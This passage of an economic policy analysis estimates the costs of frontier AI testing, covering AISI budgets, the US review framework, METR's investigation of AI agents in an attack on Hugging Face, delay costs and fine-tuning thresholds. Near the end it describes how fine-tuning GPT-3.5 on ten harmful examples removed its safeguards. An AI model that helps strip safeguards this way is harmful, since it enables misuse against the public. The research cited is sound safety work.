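All four results are well above the middle price of $1 million for a full test suite, but they come from dividing AISI's whole budget by the number of models, so they include more than the cost of testing. AISI also researches how to keep AI systems under control, advises ministers and gives out more than £15 million in grants.

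The budget leaves out other costs. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and developers may give it free access to their models. The number of models is also a poor measure of the work, because a quick check of a minor update and a month-long study of a new flagship could each count as one.

Dividing AISI's budget by staff time gives a more useful estimate. If 100 technical staff each work 46 weeks a year, a budget of £66 million comes to about £14,300 per person-week, a figure that also covers all of AISI's other spending. A test that occupied ten of them for four weeks would cost about £570,000. This is an average, and testing one more model would cost less as long as staff were free to do the work, because AISI already employs them and has built many of its tests.

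An evaluator with a fixed budget must also choose between testing more models and testing each one more thoroughly. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If AISI spent half of its £66 million on tests at £570,000 each, it could run about 58 a year. If each test cost four times as much, it could run about 14. A law that required AISI to test every new frontier model without increasing its budget could make each test less informative.

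### The US review framework

Testing is also voluntary under Executive Order 14409, whose review framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold of the order's classified cyber benchmark. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days because this limited release comes first.

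Developers can't easily budget for the framework because the benchmark and its threshold are secret, so they don't know which of their models the government will ask for. The public cost is equally unclear, because the agencies involved have many other duties.

The Federation also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

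The Federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts. Those contracts would save the cost of new laboratories and security clearances, but not the cost of staff, who would have to put other government work aside to assess an AI model.

### The UK government's case against a legal duty

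In her December speech, Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to allow independent testing before release, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). She compared it to safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The next day, on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls to make such testing a legal duty, saying the risks would not simply go away if Britain passed a law, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

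Reynolds's main concern was that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, nearly all of which come from American and Chinese companies. This is an argument about compliance costs, though he gave no figure for them. A developer would have a financial reason to leave the British market only if compliance cost more than its profit there. The price of the tests alone is unlikely to drive out a company with hundreds of millions in British sales. At the middle price, a developer releasing two models a year would pay $2 million.

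The argument would be stronger if the law also delayed releases, exposed companies to large fines or encouraged dozens of other countries to demand separate tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires external evaluation, and still sell their models in the EU. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so companies have more reason to accept its rules. Britain could reduce the added cost by accepting evaluations that developers had already completed for the EU.

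Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Developers may share a model more freely with researchers who advise them than with officials who could use the results to block its release. On this view, compulsory testing could leave the government knowing less about new models than it does now.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in the UK's rules. The two sides disagree mainly about what developers would do if Britain insisted on access. A law would secure access that developers can currently withdraw if they valued the British market enough to comply, but otherwise Britain could lose both the products and the early tests.

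The government has not ruled out all regulation. Business Quarter reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that he reserves the right to introduce protections before negotiations end. An international duty would answer Reynolds's objection, because companies couldn't avoid it by leaving one country.

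### The cost of reporting results

A government can also leave the testing to developers and require them to report the results. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies with the most advanced models or very large computing clusters to send it quarterly reports, including the results of their safety tests, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule would have implemented an order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

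The US Department of Commerce estimated that complying with the rule would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and with 15, the average would be about 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that 5,000 hours was far too low.

To check the estimate another way, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their companies would need. The table below converts the results to dollars at $150 an hour, the rate for testing staff in the earlier estimates.

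| Estimate for the first year | Hours per company | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $42,000 |
| Commerce, 15 companies | 333 | $50,000 |
| Grok | 380 | $57,000 |
| Commerce, same total but only 5 companies | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| Claude | 1,140 | $171,000 |

ChatGPT's cost estimate for this rule is 16 percent below the official one and Grok's is only 14 percent above it, so Rinehart's conclusion that the language models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did doesn't hold here. Claude's estimate is more than three times the official one, but the two would be close if Commerce's 5,000 hours covered five companies.

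The method has more serious weaknesses. None of the chatbots had records from a company that had done the work, so they could only produce plausible numbers. A different prompt might have produced different ones. Even if the chatbots agreed closely, that would be weak evidence that they were right, because they learned from much of the same text. Rinehart took the idea from a study whose researchers interviewed 1,052 people before simulating them, but he interviewed no compliance officers. He describes his estimates as "heroic" and presents them as a gut check.

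Official estimates also deserve some skepticism. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, examined 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions don't support his suggestion that agencies systematically underestimate the burden.

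Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, gave the highest estimate in the debate. She thought each business might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that is 3,800 to 5,400 hours, so a single company could need more time than Commerce expected for the whole industry. Wan's company does not develop frontier models, and Rinehart does not explain how Wan reached the figure.

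Even Claude's estimate is only about a sixth of the middle price of testing one model. Reporting would be cheap for a company that had already done the tests, but the government would learn little from it about a company that hadn't.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is one of the few for which an independent evaluator has published the resources it used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run AI models. METR took no fee, which is its standard policy.

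The investigators' time probably cost far less than the credits. METR published its findings on August 26, four weeks after the first visit began. If all three investigators had worked full time for those four weeks, at $6,000 a week each, their time would have cost $72,000. Computation would then make up 85 percent of the $472,000 total, compared with 16 percent of the middle price for a full test suite.

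Computation accounts for most of the cost because three people couldn't read all the records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A routine evaluation starts with a fixed set of tasks and produces far fewer records, so it should need much less of this work. But it has costs that METR avoided, such as building the tasks and measuring how well people perform on them. The $472,000 is therefore a rough price for investigating a large incident and can't be used as the price of an evaluation.

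OpenAI's costs are less clear. Besides supplying the credits, its staff answered questions, assembled new sets of records between visits and reviewed drafts. METR does not estimate how much time this took, and OpenAI would have had to spend some of it on its own investigation anyway.

METR worked without a fee but was not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and OpenAI's response to the incident was out of scope. The company could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

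METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected decisions about drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back, regardless of who paid its staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

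Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have given some evaluators longer-term access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

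In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can save money on each test because they already know the company's systems and can look at a model during development without negotiating access again. But the company has to host them all year, even when it releases nothing. Six people at $6,000 a week for fifty weeks would cost $1.8 million a year. If the company released two models a year and the six did nothing else, that would be $900,000 per model, nearly as much as the whole middle price.

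Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms agreed with the companies that chose them. In the US, examiners of national banks work for a federal regulator that charges the banks for supervision, and a bank can't send them away. A law could make Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements mandatory at little extra cost to the two companies, but developers without embedded evaluators would have to start from scratch.

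### Four ways to pay

A developer's reported cost can depend on who pays for each part of an evaluation, even when the test is the same. Suppose an external evaluation takes $500,000 of evaluators' time and $100,000 of the developer's staff time. It also uses computation that has a list price of $400,000 but costs the developer $200,000 to supply. The real cost is $800,000. In every row of the table below, the developer supplies the computation free.

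| Who pays the evaluators | Cost to developers | Cost to others | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | $800,000 | None | Evaluators want the developer to hire them again |
| All developers, through fees to a regulator | $800,000 | None | Developers may lobby over the fees and the regulator's priorities |
| Taxpayers | $300,000 | $500,000 | Government may avoid offending companies whose models it wants |
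| Donors | $300,000 | $500,000 | Evaluators may share the donors' views or fear losing access |

A developer that values its computation at list price would report $200,000 more in each case. One that counts only its own staff would report $100,000 when taxpayers or donors pay the evaluators. If the evaluators bought the computation at list price, the developer would gain $100,000, since it would receive $400,000 and spend $300,000. Anyone comparing a law that relies on private evaluators with one that relies on a safety institute has to add what other people pay to the developer's costs.

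Developers have the most influence when they pay evaluators directly, because they can choose one with a reputation for leniency. California's law on private verifiers forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. If developers instead paid fees to a regulator that assigned the evaluators, much of that incentive would disappear and the industry would still bear the cost. Illinois will collect fees from large developers to administer its new law, but each developer will still hire its own auditor.

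Free credits can influence a result even when the evaluator takes no other payment. The developer decides how many credits to give and how fast the evaluator may use them, and a cyber test with too little computation can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI gave METR unusually high limits, which suggests the normal ones would have slowed the work or reduced what METR could examine. A law that requires external evaluation could set a minimum amount of computation, so that a developer couldn't weaken a test by providing too little.

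Donations can spare developers the cost of testing, but they may not be enough if the law requires testing across the whole industry. Placing six evaluators in each of five companies would cost $9 million a year in staff time alone, at the same $6,000 a week each. Donors can also stop giving while the legal duty remains. Developers or taxpayers would then have to pay, and the reported cost of the law could jump even though the tests had stayed the same.

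## How much do delay and fixed costs add?

Waiting for a test can cost a developer far more than the test itself. According to a securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10 percent, a 30-day delay in releasing it would cost the company about $550 million in revenue. A full test suite costs $7 million at the high end.

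The 10 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed rise in revenue from the new model | Forgone in one day | In 30 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.8 million | $55 million | $166 million |
| 5% | $9.2 million | $277 million | $832 million |
| 10% | $18.5 million | $554 million | $1.7 billion |
| 25% | $46.2 million | $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

Even at 1 percent, four days of delay would cost more than the $7 million suite.

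Anthropic's growth suggests an upper limit on the cost of a month's delay. Its revenue rose by about 47 percent over the previous quarter. If new models had caused all of that growth and each had arrived 30 days later, revenue for the quarter would have been about $15 billion, which is $2 billion less than it was (assuming steady growth). Some of the growth probably came from extra computing capacity and new customers for older models, so the delay would have cost less than $2 billion.

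Forgone profit can be smaller than forgone revenue, because a company has to pay to run the models it sells. If running costs took 40 percent of the extra revenue, the 30-day delay would cost about $330 million in profit. However, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's statement that demand for computation has historically exceeded its capacity. A company in that position keeps its chips busy whichever model it sells, so a new model raises revenue only by earning more per chip. Running costs would then hardly change, and nearly all of the forgone revenue would be forgone profit.

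The loss happens once if the next model still arrives on schedule. If every later model slips by the same 30 days, the company loses a similar sum each time.

### When a test delays nothing

A test delays a release only if it takes longer than everything else the company has to do first:

Delay = the larger of zero and (time for tests − time for other release work)

Suppose testing takes four weeks. If the company needs six weeks to set up computing capacity, prepare its products and write documentation, the tests can run alongside that work without delaying the release. If the other work takes three weeks, the tests delay the release by a week, which costs $129 million at $18.5 million a day.

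A company losing that much would pay for faster tests. Doubling the five testing staff in the middle price would cost another $120,000, which the company would recover by releasing the model ten minutes sooner. So a developer's testing budget may rise when tests delay a release, even if the law requires nothing more.

Some tests are hard to speed up. The large laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and ran for eight weeks. If a law required a new trial of that kind before each release, and the company had nothing else left to do, it would forgo about $1 billion by waiting. That loss is a much stronger reason than the price of the trial to adopt METR's proposal to hold trials separately from individual releases.

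Fixing a problem can also take longer than finding it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. A testing law adds such a delay only when the company would otherwise have released the model with the problem. The delay still costs the company money, but the purpose of the law is to prevent such releases.

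### Testing periods and release dates

Release dates can also shorten the tests. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week before the launch that May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that automated tests had made its later evaluations more efficient.

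Automation could explain part of the change, since a computer can run a list of questions in hours. It is a less convincing explanation for the problems that testers found after two months, because a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

Both reports cover old models. For newer ones, the EU's 20 business days and the US government's 30 days suggest how long outside testers may get. If none of that time overlapped with other work, either period would cost Anthropic more than $500 million under the 10 percent assumption.

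A legal minimum on testing time would keep companies from rushing testers. But it would also delay models whose tests finished early, so a rule that specified the tests and allowed release once they were complete would cost less.

### Waiting before internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 30, 2026. His proposed federal law is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. He opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

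Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal under which companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training one or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models.

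This waiting period would not stop the company from selling the new model. Once the model had passed the required tests, customers could use it while the company's own researchers continued to work with its predecessor. The cost would therefore come from slower research. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets research back by:

Research delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

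If the new model speeds up research by 10 percent, a 60-day wait sets research back by about 5.5 days. If the next release then slipped by 5.5 days, Anthropic would forgo about $100 million, at $18.5 million a day. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set research back by 30 days and cost about $550 million. Keeping the new model off the market for those 60 days would cost $1.1 billion.

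These figures cover one waiting period, but the delays add up when each new model has to wait. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports longer waits than Amodei proposes. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement does not confirm the model. Lifland also assumes that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he acknowledges is generous.

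Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the first of those models reached customers six weeks late, and it would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the company would forgo about $780 million. Progress in general might slow much less. Lifland's model suggests the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

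Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

### The same bill for a smaller company

The cost of delay rises with a company's revenue, while the cost of a test or an audit may be nearly the same for every company. The comparison below uses the middle total from the SB 1047 estimate, about $3 million a year for testing, compliance staff and an audit. It assumes that each developer releases one model a year, which would raise its revenue by 10 percent.

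| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Tests, staff and audit | $3 million | $3 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% | 15% |
| Revenue forgone in a 30-day delay | $82 million | $164,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Delay is the main concern for the large developer, and the fixed cost is the main concern for the small one. The Future Society similarly estimated that compliance takes a larger share of the investment in smaller models. The large developer probably already has a testing team, which lowers its incremental cost.

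A small developer could spend less by choosing cheaper tests. The low total for SB 1047 was about $800,000, or 4 percent of this company's revenue, but it includes no red-teamers and no laboratory trial. A regulator that accepted cheaper tests from small developers would learn less about their models, which can be as dangerous as a large company's if they have the same capabilities.

The table understates the cost of delay for a startup that has nothing else to sell. It would have no income while it waited but would still have to pay its staff. If it spent $2 million a month, a 30-day delay would use up $2 million of its investors' money.

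### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers with costs that richer companies could more easily afford. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that the threshold is about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models.

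Sacks had already criticized that threshold in October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft federal safety bill in Congress. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The 10^25 figure comes from that draft, but Amodei's proposed waiting period uses a different test. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", which would leave out most small developers however much computation they used. The draft bill did not contain the waiting period. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explaining that the company was still working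 out whether and how to turn its pacing ideas into legislation.

Sacks has a good argument against using 10^25 FLOP as the only threshold. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at an amortized cost of $40 million, so 10^25 FLOP would have cost roughly $20 million in 2023. If computation became 30 percent cheaper every year, the same amount would cost about $7 million in 2026 and $2.4 million in 2029. Many startups could afford a run at those prices. A $3 million compliance bill would add more than 40 percent to the cost of a $7 million training run.

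Lawmakers can avoid this problem by adding a second threshold, as SB 1047 did with training costs and the three state laws do with revenue for most of their duties. For a company with revenue just above the states' $500 million threshold, the middle total would be 0.6 percent of revenue and the high total 2.7 percent. The EU presumes systemic risk based on compute alone, at 10^25 FLOP, so Sacks's criticism fits the European law better than the American ones. However, the Code of Practice allows simplified compliance for smaller firms.

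A revenue threshold would miss a company that raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model before selling anything. A threshold that counted either revenue or research spending would cover that company and still exclude most startups.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability costs small companies little unless their product causes harm. But a company worth $50 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than the possible harm justifies. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

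Sacks also called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning it would use the law to protect established companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The fixed cost of testing gives established companies some protection from small rivals, but not much from a serious competitor, which would need hundreds of millions of dollars for computation anyway. The waiting period could even work against the leading company if it covered only models that advanced the frontier, because that company would have to wait while one catching up could use its new model at once.

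Critics who want stricter rules had the opposite complaint about the draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim and Sacks could both be right, since a bill can cover many companies and still require too little of the most dangerous ones.

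### When rivals have to wait too

If only one developer delays a release, it may lose customers to its competitors. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That may be why Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself while proposing 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

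A waiting period that applies to every company removes much of this competitive cost. Suppose seven of the ten percentage points of extra revenue from a new Anthropic model would come from other companies' customers, and three from new demand. If Anthropic alone waits 30 days, it forgoes the full $554 million. If its rivals also have to wait, the new models that would have won their customers back arrive late too, and Anthropic forgoes only the new demand, or about $166 million. When Anthropic waits alone, the other companies receive the difference of nearly $390 million, so the industry as a whole does not lose it.

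The gap grows if customers don't come back. If waiting alone caused customers who provide 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue to leave for a year, the company would lose about $670 million more.

Customers are still harmed when every company waits. In Gan's economic model, slower research into new capabilities means that customers get better AI models later and wait longer for the computing capacity that the research is using. The second effect matters only if the company can use those research chips to serve customers. If it can't, delay harms customers much less.

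The competitive argument may explain why AI companies are asking for rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that they may simply want to block new competitors. Their support for rules doesn't show which motive is stronger, because a company with either motive would want its rivals to face the same duty. Their position on exemptions would be better evidence, since a company trying to block newcomers would oppose exempting companies below a high revenue threshold.

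A common duty to test protects developers only from rivals that must also obey it. A US law can require foreign companies to test the models they sell in the United States, but it can't stop them from using untested models in their own research. If Chinese developers were six months behind, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months in Lifland's forecast would use up most of the American lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China down. He supports restricting exports of advanced chips, for example. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China.

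Ordinary testing before release puts less of that lead at risk, because the developer can use the new model for research while the testers work. The main cost of this testing is lost sales, and a foreign rival can take those only if customers are willing and allowed to buy from it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to include. Their developers may have no American office and no sales to lose. A law could forbid American cloud companies to host an open model until someone had tested it, but customers could still run a downloaded copy on their own computers. Companies that sell access to similar models would still be at a competitive disadvantage while they waited.

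## When does a fine-tuned or updated model have to be tested again?

The estimates so far cover testing a model before its release, but both developers and customers keep changing models afterward. California and the EU have rules for changed models, though several of these rules determine only who is responsible for the new version, not whether anyone has to test it.

### How a model changes after its first test

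A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, changes some or all of them. A developer might fine-tune a model to make it better at programming, and a hospital might fine-tune the same model on its own records. Other changes leave the weights alone and alter what the model reads or what it can do with its answers. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, sort the main kinds of change in roughly this way:

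| Change | Alters the weights? | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Developer or customer |
| Removing specific knowledge (unlearning) | Yes | Developer |
| Compressing the model by deleting or rounding weights | Yes | Developer, or anyone with an open-weight model |
| Continued training during use | Yes | Developer, or software on a user's own computer |
| New tools or a new scaffold | No | Developer or customer |
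| Better prompts | No | Anyone |
| Stored memory | No | Developer, customer or user |

With stored memory, software saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads next time, whereas continued training changes the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model on a laptop that learns its user's habits by fine-tuning itself on feedback. After a month, each of a thousand users could have a model with different weights.

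Weight changes are a poor guide to whether a model has become more dangerous. Compression changes the weights but usually makes a model slightly less capable. In AISI's cyber tests, a higher token limit let models complete much longer tasks without any change to their weights.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

The rule for fine-tuned models changed several times in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. An early version made the original developer responsible for everything anyone built on its model. The amendment that first limited this, quoted in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, applied when someone fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computation used to train it. The result no longer counted as a derivative of the original, and the person who fine-tuned it became responsible for it. Mowshowitz thought this fair, because below 25 percent the original developer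 had done most of the work.

The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June 2024 replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's final text kept that threshold and added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers the effect significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of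 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Rule | Line if the original used 10^26 FLOP | Line if the original used 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, earlier text: 25% of the original | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| SB 1047, committee's text: fixed amount | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| SB 1047, final text: fixed amount and over $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
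| EU guidelines: one third of the original | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| EU guidelines, original unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The three versions of SB 1047 and the main EU rule set similar thresholds for fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the thresholds diverge as models grow. At 10^27 FLOP, California's fixed threshold would have been 3 percent of the original computation, so it would have moved responsibility to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning than the EU rule does.

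The $10 million condition would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million, well above $10 million. With computation getting 30 percent cheaper each year, the condition would have started to matter after a little over three years.

Under SB 1047, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a model if another company spent less than $10 million fine-tuning it. Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said that anyone who spent less than that "has no obligations". Each company's spending counted separately, so if five companies had each spent $9 million fine-tuning the same model in turn, none of them would have become responsible for the result. Calvin expected ordinary legal standards to stop companies from splitting the work on purpose.

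The final text contains what looks like a drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, this means that a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer might have had no obligations for the most common kind of fine-tuning. The legislature seems to have meant the opposite, since the bill also required developers to describe in detail how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

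Even on that broader reading, SB 1047 would not have required a separate test for each derivative. The developer would have had to assess the original model before release, using a procedure that took possible derivatives into account, so the cost would have come from making that first test broad enough. If the developer had already filed an initial compliance statement for the original, it would not have had to file another initial statement for a derivative.

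The Commission's reasoning supports the same conclusion. It justifies moving the duty to whoever makes a large modification by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a big change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the Commission expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes.

Under the fallback for unknown computation, a developer's secrecy can lower the threshold at which a customer becomes responsible. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and keeps the figure secret, a customer who can't estimate it becomes responsible at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold that would otherwise apply. The June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 avoided this by requiring the original developer to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had become responsible.

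A customer who modifies a model enough to cross the EU threshold takes on substantial costs. If the model has systemic risk, the guidelines require the customer to notify the European Commission and meet the same evaluation duties as any other provider of such a model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies need to document only the modification itself, but this limit applies just to the ordinary documentation duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to cross the threshold.

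Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's servers and never hold the weights. The guidelines leave open who counts as the modifier in that case, but name control over the weights as a potentially important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, its continuing duty to assess its model could extend to every customer's fine-tuned version.

### 200,000 tokens against 13 trillion

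The California committee doubted that its own line made sense. It cited OpenAI's claim that the behavior of its models begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications, which the committee considered approximately right but not entirely reliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens:

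13,000,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 65,000,000

Training a model on one token takes about the same computation in fine-tuning as in the original training, so this fine-tuning would use about one 65-millionth of the original computation. For GPT-4, that is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which would cost roughly 60 cents at the amortized price of the original run. California's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 100 million times higher.

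The committee called this "a clear disconnect". It also questioned whether a model's original developer could guarantee its safety after others had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computation.

The comparison does not show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous, since a change in behavior could be as harmless as shorter answers. The committee expected evidence of whether fine-tuning on so little data could be dangerous to emerge later, and proposed letting a regulator revise the threshold from 2027. The final bill kept a version of that power but, as Calvin explains, no agency could have changed the $10 million condition. Even if evidence had shown that a $1,000 fine-tuning run was dangerous, the person who carried it out would not have been responsible under the bill.

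Lowering the threshold to 200,000 tokens would also have failed, because it would have caught nearly every company that fine-tunes a model, including those that only want shorter answers. Although computation is a reasonable way to judge who did most of the work of building a model, it is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed.

### What small amounts of fine-tuning can do

Experiments since 2023 have shown more clearly how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. When they tested the model on several hundred other harmful requests, the share it answered harmfully had risen from under 2 percent to almost 90 percent. Fine-tuning on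 ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though much less, so a customer could cause the problem without meaning to.

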